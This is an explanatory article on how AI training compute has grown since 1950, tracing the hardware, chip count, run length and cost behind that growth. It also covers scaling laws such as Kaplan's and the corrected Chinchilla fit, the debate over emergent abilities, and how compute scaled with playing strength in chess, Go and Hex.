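GPT-6 Astra is a fairer test of the 4–5× rule because it came out more than two years after Epoch AI published the rule. Its estimated training compute is about half of what growth of 4× a year from GPT-3 would have given, and a seventh of what 5× would have given. Actual growth between the two models averaged about 3.6× a year. Much of the shortfall is recent. In the 14 months between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, the largest known run only doubled, while growth of 5× a year would have made it more than six times larger. Two uncertain estimates can't establish a slowdown, and another company may have trained a larger model without disclosing it. But the latest record doesn't support rounding the growth rate up to 5×.

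A simpler rule based on OpenAI's own models was much less accurate. Each GPT generation had used about 100 times the compute of the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the AI news site Transformer. But Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on later stages of training. GPT-6 Astra, two generations after GPT-4, used about 50 times GPT-4's compute, rather than the 10,000 times implied by the old pattern.

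### Three eras, one bend or a smooth curve?

If growth had accelerated smoothly, the points on the logarithmic chart would follow a steepening curve. Epoch AI tested one such curve, hyperbolic growth, on the data since 2010. For notable models, it fitted slightly worse than a straight line, though it fitted better in about a quarter of the resampled datasets. For frontier models, it didn't fit better in any of them, because growth at the frontier has slowed since 2018.

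It is harder to rule out acceleration over the whole period since 1950. Sevilla and colleagues saw no jump around 2010, and the modern trend has almost the same slope if it starts in 2012 instead. The largest known training runs suggest an earlier and more gradual change. Their compute grew by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year between the back-propagation network of 1986 and Bengio's language model of 2003, by about 0.5 a year from then until AlphaGo Zero in 2017, and by about 0.4 a year since. These rates depend on a few unusual systems, and the early data have many gaps, but they are still a reason not to treat 2010 as a precise turning point.

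For notable models as a group, a single change in the growth rate of training compute around 2010 best summarizes the evidence. Compute doubled about every 21 months before then and about every six months afterward, and adding a later change does not reliably improve the fit. Describing frontier models requires a second, smaller change around 2018. The third era adds little, since a temporary lead by a few companies explains the same models without a separate trend.

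Training compute grew much faster after 2010 than before, by any of these estimates. The trend line that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to systems from before 2010 rises by 9.8 orders of magnitude in 58 years. Their line for all models from 2010 to 2022 rises by 7.8 orders of magnitude in 12 years, from 10^15 to 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Training compute at the frontier grew by 9.3 orders of magnitude in the 14 years from AlexNet to GPT-6 Astra.

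Starting from AlexNet makes growth look faster, though, because SB-LM had already used three times as much compute in 2007. Since SB-LM, the record has risen by 8.9 orders of magnitude in 19 years, or 2.9× a year instead of 4.6×. Even at that slower rate, the largest runs gained nearly as many orders of magnitude in two decades as typical systems had gained in the six decades before 2010.

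## What made the growth possible?

Higher spending accounts for most of the growth in training compute since 2010. Before then, cheaper computing alone could explain nearly all of the growth. Computing has kept getting cheaper, but developers have also bought far more chips and run them for longer.

### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Growth in training compute is the product of growth in the number of chips, their peak speed, their utilisation and the length of training runs. Epoch AI fitted trends to three of these factors, using frontier models released since 2018.

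| Factor | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50× to 1.91× | 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37× to 1.71× | 33% |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36× to 1.48× | 27% |

Multiplying the central estimates gives 3.6× a year, less than the 4.2× that Epoch AI measured for training compute. Developers disclose different details about different models, so each rate comes from a slightly different set of models. When Epoch AI used only models with all three figures, the combined rate was 4.3×.

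Utilisation added little, rising about 1.1× a year among the 22 models with an estimate. A forum commenter, in *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, found that utilisation had varied by less than a factor of two over six years. Engineers kept improving the software, but larger clusters lost more time to communication between chips.

These rates explain growth of about 4× a year, not the 5× that Epoch AI reports for frontier language models since 2020. In that group, run length grew more slowly, at about 1.4× a year by Epoch AI's estimate. If chip speed and utilisation rose at the rates above, the number of chips must have grown about 2.3× a year:

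2.3 × 1.4 × 1.41 × 1.1 ≈ 5

Nobody has measured the 2.3×; it is inferred from the other figures. It is faster than the long-run trend in cluster size. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* compares the 800 graphics chips used for a Google network in 2016 with the 16,384 H100s Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, an increase of about 1.5× a year. OpenAI's use of more than 100,000 chips for GPT-6 Astra suggests faster growth since then.

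The contribution of longer training runs is also uncertain. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in compute since 2018 to them, based on the estimate that run length grew 1.53× a year. If run length grew 1.4× a year and compute grew 5×, the share would be about a fifth. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives a still lower growth rate for run length, 1.15× a year, or fourfold over ten years.

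GPT-3 and GPT-6 Astra show how the factors combine. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100 chips in about two weeks, according to Epoch AI. Finishing in that time at 25% utilisation would have taken about 8,000 chips. The figures for GPT-6 Astra assume 100,000 Blackwell chips at 40% utilisation.

| Factor | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Increase | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 8,000 | 100,000 | 13× | 1.5× |
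| Peak speed per chip (FLOP/s) | 1.25 × 10^14 | 2.5 × 10^15 | 20× | 1.6× |
| Length of the run | 14 days | 116 days | 8× | 1.4× |
| Utilisation | 25% | 40% | 1.6× | 1.1× |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3 × 10^23 | 10^27 | 3,300× | 3.6× |

The factors are bound to multiply to the right total, because the chip count for GPT-3 and the run length for GPT-6 Astra both come from working backwards. The split between the factors could easily be different. With 200,000 chips, for example, the GPT-6 Astra run would have taken only two months.

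### From graphics cards to AI chips

Until about 2010, most researchers trained neural networks on central processors, the general-purpose chips that run ordinary software. A central processor has a few powerful cores that work through varied instructions quickly. Training a neural network mostly involves repeating the same multiplication and addition on millions of pairs of numbers, and most of the multiplications can run at the same time. Drawing a video game is similar, since a computer can calculate each pixel's colour separately. Graphics chips (GPUs) therefore have hundreds or thousands of simple units working in parallel. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that made it much easier to use its graphics chips for other calculations, and within a few years several groups were training neural networks on them.

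Two image-recognition systems from 2012 show how much difference graphics cards made. Google trained one on 16,000 processor cores, spread over a thousand machines, for three days. At the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards in five to six days. Epoch AI estimates that the two runs used similar amounts of compute, 6.0 × 10^17 FLOP for Google's and 4.7 × 10^17 for AlexNet. The gaming cards had a combined peak speed of about 3.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which implies that AlexNet's training ran at around 30% of that peak. Google's cores averaged only about 1.4 × 10^8 FLOP/s each, far below their capacity, so part of the contrast comes from the difficulty of splitting one training run across so many machines.

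Chips designed for neural networks came next. Google began using its tensor processing unit (TPU) in 2015, at first only to run trained models, and introduced a version that could also train them in 2017. The core of a TPU is a grid of multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours. This lets the chip use each number fetched from memory in many multiplications, so it spends less time waiting for data. In 2017, Nvidia added tensor cores, which do the same kind of arithmetic, to its V100 chip.

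The V100's peak speed was 13 times the P100 figure used earlier for the first transformer, but the P100 figure was for 32-bit arithmetic and the V100 figure was for 16-bit. In 32-bit arithmetic, the V100 was only about one and a half times as fast. Most of the jump came from tensor cores and the use of less precise numbers.

A 16-bit number takes up half the memory of a 32-bit one, and multiplying it needs much less circuitry. Training can tolerate the extra rounding error because each adjustment to the parameters averages over many examples. According to Epoch AI, lower precision cut the electricity needed for a given amount of training by a factor of eight over ten years, and more efficient hardware cut it by a further factor of 12. Developers can't repeat the gain from lower precision many times, since 8-bit and 4-bit formats leave few bits to remove.

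Developers also had to connect the chips. In ordinary training, each chip processes part of a batch and then shares its results with the others before the next update, so a slow network leaves chips idle. xAI's Colossus site in Memphis reached the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. It could have completed GPT-3's two-week training run in under two hours. The computing power of the largest site then doubled about every seven months, and by November 2026 the largest, Colossus 2, had the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s by Epoch AI's estimate. Developers are also no longer strictly limited to a single site. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across several clusters.

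### Catching up with the available hardware

Epoch AI's tentative explanation for the 2018 slowdown involves unused hardware, which it calls a "compute overhang". Comparing training runs with the fastest publicly ranked supercomputer of the time is one way to test this explanation. In 2012 that was Sequoia, an American government machine that performed 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second in the ranking test. At that speed, it would have finished AlexNet's training in about half a minute. Google's translation system of September 2016 took 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP to train, which would have occupied the fastest machine at that time for 20 hours. Training GPT-3, from May 2020, would have occupied the fastest machine at that time for 23 days.

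By this measure, the largest runs grew about 2,500-fold relative to the best hardware between 2012 and 2016, but only 28-fold between 2016 and 2020. The overhang account predicts this pattern. However, the comparison uses three hand-picked runs, and the rankings are based on 64-bit arithmetic, which is more precise than training needs. The hardware was also less available than the comparison suggests. In 2012 nobody had good software for training one network on thousands of graphics chips, and a university team would probably not have been given time on Sequoia to classify photographs.

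Spending on hardware also had room to grow because it started low. The two gaming cards used to train AlexNet sold for about $500 each. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the hardware OpenAI used to train GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy.

### Cheaper computing and bigger budgets

A training run costs much less than the hardware it uses, because the developer can use the chips again. Cottier and colleagues start with the purchase price of the chips, servers and network, work out how much value they lose during the run as newer hardware comes out, and add the cost of electricity. For GPT-4, this comes to $40 million, a twentieth of the hardware's purchase price. Epoch AI calculates costs for later models in a similar way, in 2023 dollars.

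| Training run | Cost | Training compute (FLOP) | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | $2 million | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^17 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | $40 million | 2.1 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^17 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | $500 million | 5 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^18 |

From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the cost of a training run rose 250-fold in about five years, or 2.9× a year. Compute per dollar rose about sixfold, or 1.4× a year. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for three quarters of the growth in training compute and cheaper computing for one quarter.

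Cottier and colleagues consider their cost estimates for individual models accurate only to within a factor of three or four for models trained on GPUs, and a factor of five for those trained on TPUs. Estimates based on cloud rental prices are about twice as high on average. For Grok 4, Epoch AI estimated $490 million using either rental prices or hardware depreciation, but both calculations use the same uncertain estimate of chip-hours. If the 250-fold rise in cost is wrong by a factor of three in either direction, annual growth could be anywhere from 2.4× to 3.6×.

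Epoch AI's published rates span almost the same range. Cottier and colleagues found that costs for the ten largest models grew 2.4× a year from 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0× to 3.1×), or 2.9× without the models trained on TPUs. The rate on Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard is 3.5×.

The estimated growth in chip performance per dollar depends on how analysts treat numerical precision. Cottier and colleagues use 1.38× a year, the rate for 32-bit arithmetic. The long-run chart in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses the same precision, so it may understate the gains for AI training. An eightfold gain from lower precision over ten years contributes another 1.23× a year, bringing the rate to about 1.7×. Multiplying this by cost growth of 2.4× a year gives 4.1×, close to the measured growth in frontier compute since 2018.

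Epoch AI calculated performance per dollar since 2023 by dividing the total performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. It rose 1.49× a year after inflation (90% confidence interval 1.36× to 1.66×). It barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Multiplying 1.49× by the dashboard's 3.5× gives 5.2×, roughly the growth Epoch AI reports for frontier language models. The match is approximate because the two rates cover different periods and Epoch AI's performance measure gives less weight to lower-precision operations than a simple count would.

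Some of the growth in performance per chip came from buyers paying more for each chip. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, has about 200 times the performance of the P100 of 2016 but costs 5.5 times as much, so performance per dollar improved 37-fold. Companies that design their own chips can avoid part of that price. Epoch AI estimates that Google got about two and a half times as much performance per dollar from its TPU v6e as buyers got from the GB300, mainly because Google pays its manufacturing partners without also paying Nvidia's profit margin.

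Developing a model requires paying for research staff as well as hardware and electricity. Cottier and colleagues estimated that staff, counting their pay in company shares, accounted for 29–49% of the development cost of four large models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, and energy for only 2–6%.

### The labs' total compute

The companies behind the largest training runs have expanded their total computing power about as fast as the runs have grown. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. (A gigawatt is enough for roughly a million American homes.) That capacity roughly tripled each year, and computing power grew faster because newer chips perform more operations per watt. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4×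 a year, from the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips to 1.7 million.

Anthropic started from a lower level but has grown faster recently. It reportedly spent about $3 billion on compute in the first quarter of 2026 and $6 billion in the second. In the third quarter it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. These figures somewhat overstate the growth in computing power, because the price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in early 2026.

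A lab's total compute is much larger than the compute used in any single training run. OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 could have performed about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation, roughly 20 times the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra. Much of a lab's capacity goes to answering users' questions, and the rest has to cover experiments, failed attempts and models that the company never releases, as well as those it does. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training and $1.8 billion on inference. GPT-4.5, which it trained that year, accounted for only about a tenth of the research and training spending.

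Total compute can grow much faster than the largest training run. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power during 2025, while the largest known training run only doubled in the 14 months between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra. A chip shortage is unlikely to be the main reason for the slower growth, since OpenAI could have done a much larger run by cutting back some of its other work.

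## Why does more training compute make a model better, and by how much?

More training compute lets a developer train a model with more parameters, on more data, or both. Either change makes a language model better at predicting text, and simple formulas describe this improvement well. The formulas are much less useful for predicting what the model will be able to do.

### Measuring prediction error

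The formulas concern loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A researcher gives the model the first three words, finds the probability it assigns to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The result is 0.69 if the model gave "chocolate" a 50% chance and 4.6 if it gave it a 1% chance. The loss is the average of this number over every token in a large body of text.

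Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because text isn't fully predictable. For example, "music" is only one of many words that people write after "I really like".

### The power law of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. When they chose the best model size for each compute budget, loss followed a power law:

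L(C) = (2.7 × 10^28 / C)^0.050

Here C is training compute in FLOP. In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always has the same proportional effect on the output. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

Changing the network's ratio of width to depth 40-fold had only a slight effect on the loss, provided the number of parameters stayed the same. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend levelling off, but they expected it to do so eventually, because the formula otherwise takes the loss to zero.

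"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also gave a rule for dividing a growing compute budget, C, between model size and training text. The best number of parameters grew as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger but train it on only 1.9 times as much text. The large models of the next two years fitted this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, yet all three trained on about 300 billion tokens.

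### Balancing parameters and data

DeepMind researchers then found that these models were much too large for their budgets. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted a formula that separates the effects of size and data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, which should equal the unpredictability of the text. A/N^α is the loss added because a finite model has no room for some of the regularities in the text. B/D^β is the loss added because training data is finite, so some patterns come up too rarely for the model to learn them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that when N and D are out of balance, either extra data mostly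 repeats patterns that a small model can't represent, or extra parameters remain undertrained for lack of data.

The best balance follows from the rule that compute is about 6ND. Adding 1% to the parameters costs the same as adding 1% to the tokens. The extra parameters reduce the loss by about 1% of αA/N^α, and the extra tokens reduce it by about 1% of βB/D^β. If one of these gains were larger, the developer could move some compute towards it and get a lower loss for the same budget. At the best split they must therefore be equal:

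αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Combining this with C = 6ND gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

When α and β are nearly equal, both exponents are close to one half. Parameters and data should then grow at about the same rate, each by a factor of 3.2 for every tenfold increase in compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues reached nearly the same answer by two methods that don't need the formula. In the first, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and recorded which had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In the second, they set nine compute budgets and looked for the model size with the lowest loss for each. The exponents for parameters were 0.50 with the first method and 0.49 with the second.

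To test the result, they trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. Chinchilla also had a better method for updating its parameters and a slightly different tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), so the changes in model size and data may not explain the whole gain. Still, a gain this large at about the same compute shows that total FLOP alone doesn't determine a model's ability.

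Much of the disagreement between the two papers comes from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually reduce it gradually, and the small steps at the end lower the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for nearly all their runs. Partway through such a run, the loss is higher than the same model would have reached on a schedule planned to end there, so short training looked worse than it was. The bias was probably strongest for small budgets, where it favoured small models trained for longer, so the best model size seemed to rise more steeply with compute than it really does. Many of the 2020 models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of those in the 2022 analysis had over 500 million. The relationship curves slightly, so a fit to smaller models gives a different slope.

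### A corrected formula and a worked example

The constants in the 2022 paper were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to 240 data points, which they recovered from the positions and colours of dots in one of the 2022 paper's charts.

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) | 1.693 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 |
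| Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 1.817 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

The original constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's scale should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained on 20 and the other two methods also supported 20. The published error margins were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of the paper's lead authors later confirmed that the fitting program had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, and the smaller numbers made it stop too early. The corrected fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the rest of the paper. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) found that roughly the same ratio was best on a different collection of text.

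With the corrected constants, the best split and the predicted loss at each budget are as follows.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 29 billion | 570 billion | 2.032 | |
| 10^24 | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 1.960 | 0.072 |
| 10^25 | 310 billion | 5.3 trillion | 1.912 | 0.048 |
| 10^26 | 1.0 trillion | 16 trillion | 1.880 | 0.032 |
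| 10^27 | 3.3 trillion | 50 trillion | 1.859 | 0.021 |

Each tenfold increase in training compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor E, so each further increase lowers the loss by a smaller amount. Halving the loss above E takes about 49 times as much compute.

In the formula, a larger model can only partly make up for limited data. With 300 billion tokens, the data penalty is 0.132 at any model size, so the loss can't fall below 1.949. A balanced run with 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about five times GPT-3's compute, would reach the same loss as an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens.

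*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 training tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A developer who expects many users may prefer a smaller model trained on far more text, because it costs less to run.

The bottom rows of the table also extrapolate far beyond the data. The largest of the nine fixed budgets was 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and 10^27 is over 300,000 times that. At 10^21 FLOP, the original and corrected constants predict losses within about 0.01 of each other. At 10^27, the original constants predict a loss of 1.764, which is lower than the corrected floor. That floor has a standard error of 0.03, nearly as large as the 0.042 gap between it and the loss the corrected constants predict at 10^27, so the fit can't determine how much improvement is left.

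*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well the 2022 formula extrapolates. It fitted the formula to the runs in the original data that used less compute, then predicted the loss of runs that used up to 50 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. The formula had fitted the full dataset well, but its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

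### Small changes in loss

The corrected formula gives a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla. The difference is only 0.026, but Chinchilla scored nearly eight percentage points higher on MMLU.

The reason is that loss is an average over every token, and most tokens, such as the second half of a common phrase, take little skill to predict. Suppose one token in a hundred requires a certain kind of calculation, and a model goes from giving the right answer a 5% chance to giving it nearly 100%. The loss on those tokens falls by about 3, but the average falls by only 0.03, which is roughly the whole gain from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in the table.

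By the same arithmetic, a fall of 0.03 in loss could equally come from slightly better guesses at thousands of ordinary words, so researchers have to test a model to find out what it can do.

### Predicting benchmark scores

In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI tested how well training compute predicts scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. He fitted curves to the scores of smaller models and used them to predict the scores of models trained with ten times the compute. The average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. For individual BIG-Bench tasks it was 18 points, which can be the difference between a model that is useful for a task and one that isn't.

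In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan and colleagues used the published scores of dozens of existing models instead of training a new series, which is expensive. A few underlying abilities accounted for most of the variation in benchmark scores. Within each family of models, these abilities rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, but some families got more ability from the same compute than others.

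Many later studies predict benchmark scores in two steps, as *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes. Researchers first fit loss as a function of compute, often using the loss on the benchmark's own questions instead of general text. They then fit the score as a function of loss, typically with an S-shaped curve, since scores start near the level of random guessing and can't exceed 100%. An error in the first step carries over into the second. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) instead fits accuracy directly to training FLOP and reports that accuracy rises predictably.

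Such results are most convincing for models that share the same data and training method, which models on the market don't. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training after the main run, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, can change its scores a great deal without changing its pre-training compute. Training on material that resembles the tests makes scores look more predictable, but also makes newer models look better for reasons unrelated to scale. The paper therefore estimates the best score that models reach at a given level of compute, rather than the average.

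Performance on individual tasks is still hard to predict. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that some tasks improve steadily with scale, some level off and a few get worse. Its method trains a neural network to predict a model's accuracy from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens, instead of choosing a curve in advance. Across 66 tasks, the average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves. These errors are much smaller than Owen's, but the method can use scores the model has already reached during training, which aren't available to a forecaster who knows only the budget of a future run.

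The main training run also accounts for less of a model's ability than it once did. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models with downloadable parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. A linear formula using loss before post-training and release date explained 90% of the variation in their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which the formulas for pre-training don't cover.

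### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Jason Wei and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that some abilities are absent from smaller models but present in larger ones, so nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller ones. If they were right, a smooth fall in loss would be little help in predicting when a particular skill, useful or dangerous, will appear.

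Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps often come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. The table shows a made-up case in which the loss per answer token is 1.0 at 10^21 FLOP and falls by a third with each tenfold increase in compute, as the loss above the floor does in the corrected formula.

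| Training compute (FLOP) | Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 10^23 | 64% | 1.2% |
| 10^25 | 82% | 14% |
| 10^27 | 92% | 43% |

Someone testing only whole answers would see almost no improvement up to 10^23 FLOP and then a steep rise. The token-by-token score improves throughout, so someone tracking it would have had warning of the rise.

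*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, a 2025 study, gives a real example of this. It tested 19 models on reasoning problems with several steps. Scores stayed near zero as compute increased, then rose sharply. The researchers fitted a trend to all but the best five models and used it to predict how well those five would do at each step. The predictions were accurate for every step except the last, a simple division. It is more likely that small errors in the earlier steps had been adding up and spoiling the final answer than that large models suddenly learned to divide.

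But better scoring doesn't remove every jump. Du and colleagues (2024) trained models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same data and compared their performance on 12 tasks with their pre-training loss, rather than with their size or compute. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain point, then began to improve. The turning point remained when the researchers used continuous measures that give partial credit, according to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). Du and colleagues proposed calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

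This doesn't contradict the argument about scoring, since a continuous measure can still bend sharply. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, reports that when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting values, some copies acquire a skill and others don't. The average over many copies can then rise gradually with scale, even though each copy either has the skill or lacks it, and a developer who trains one very large model sees only one copy's result.

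Some apparent jumps may also depend less on the task than on how the model is instructed. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports the argument that larger models are better at learning from examples in a prompt, and that instruction training helps them more than it helps smaller ones. A test that relies on either would show a new ability in large models, whatever its subject.

The metric argument offers forecasters some reassurance, but only if they already know which skill to measure. Recent loss figures from OpenAI illustrate the problem. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published them in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that developers should track AI progress by loss. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据* (Yang, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports that GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 and that models at about 0.76 could solve long-standing open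 problems in mathematics. (OpenAI measured these losses on its own computer code, so they aren't comparable with the losses in the tables above.) Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

The same figures can't test the scaling laws, because OpenAI plotted loss against date, not compute. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Without knowing how much compute each model used, outsiders can't tell whether larger training runs or better methods caused the change. Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 scaling paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, has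 since published a similar curve for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training.

### Why a power law?

Part of the explanation may be that text follows power laws. A few words, facts and constructions are very common, and a huge number are rare. Eric Michaud and colleagues built a theory on this idea in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). Suppose text contains many separate patterns, and the k-th most common appears with frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α). A model that has learned the n most common patterns makes avoidable errors only on the rest, whose combined frequency is roughly proportional to 1/n^α. If the number of patterns a model can hold is proportional to its parameter count N, its avoidable loss is proportional to 1/N^α, the size penalty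 in the 2022 formula.

This would explain the diminishing returns, because each new batch of patterns is rarer than the last. It would also explain how abilities can appear abruptly while loss falls smoothly. A model might learn any one pattern suddenly, but loss is an average over thousands of patterns, so learning one would barely change it.

Power laws in the data can't be the whole explanation, though. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes small transformers trained to predict random walks on a randomly connected network of 8,000 points. Neither the network nor the walks contain a power law, but loss still followed one as the models and datasets grew. An exponential curve had about 7 times the power law's squared error for model size and 24 times for data.

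The exact form of the 2022 formula has even less theory behind it. The same paper notes that adding separate penalties for size and data often fits worse than other methods and conflicts with theoretical results for some simple models. Its main advantages are that it is easy to interpret and gives a usable way to divide a budget.

The values of α and β come from curve fitting, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cautions that such exponents may not be universal. A developer who changes the training text or the network's design therefore needs to refit them with new small runs before using the formula to plan a large one.

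## How has measured ability followed compute?

Performance has risen with computing power in the fields where researchers have recorded both, usually by a similar amount for each tenfold increase in compute. Experiments that change little except the compute confirm that it causes part of the rise. It is harder to tell from history how large that part is, because programs and data improved and budgets grew in the same years.

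### Chess and Go

Games offer the longest comparison, because their players have used the same kind of rating for decades. In the Elo system, the gap between two ratings predicts the result of a match. A player rated d points above an opponent should win this share of the points:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collects the ratings and hardware of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, enough to turn an even match into an 80% score. The engineers who planned Deep Blue had expected about 200. For Go programs since 1990, the same increase was associated with a gain of 246 points.

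Nearly all of the computing power in the chess data was used for playing, not training. Most of these programs didn't learn, but searched through possible moves during the game. The number of positions to search multiplies with each turn, which explains why each tenfold increase in computing power brought a similar gain. If each player has ten possible moves, looking four turns ahead means examining 10,000 positions, five turns 100,000 and six turns a million. A computer ten times as fast can therefore search one turn further, regardless of how many turns ahead it could already search.

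Thompson and colleagues conclude that steady gains in performance require exponentially more computing power. In chess and Go, this partly reflects the use of Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. Ten times the computing power adds 242 Elo points, which multiplies the odds of winning by four. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes the same equivalence in later experiments, where a straight line in Elo corresponds to a power law in playing strength.

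### Training compute in Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, tested the effect of training compute directly. He trained about 200 agents to play Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. They learned through AlphaZero, DeepMind's method of training a network through games against itself. Jones varied network size, training length and board size, and kept most other settings fixed. He saved 2,800 versions of the agents during training and rated them by playing them against each other, with 1,024 games per pair.

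With very little training compute, the agents played no better than at random. Above a threshold, the best agents gained 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute, until they played perfectly. When the board grew by one row and column, perfect play required seven times as much compute, but the gain per tenfold increase was still 500 points. Jones could therefore predict results on large boards from results on small ones.

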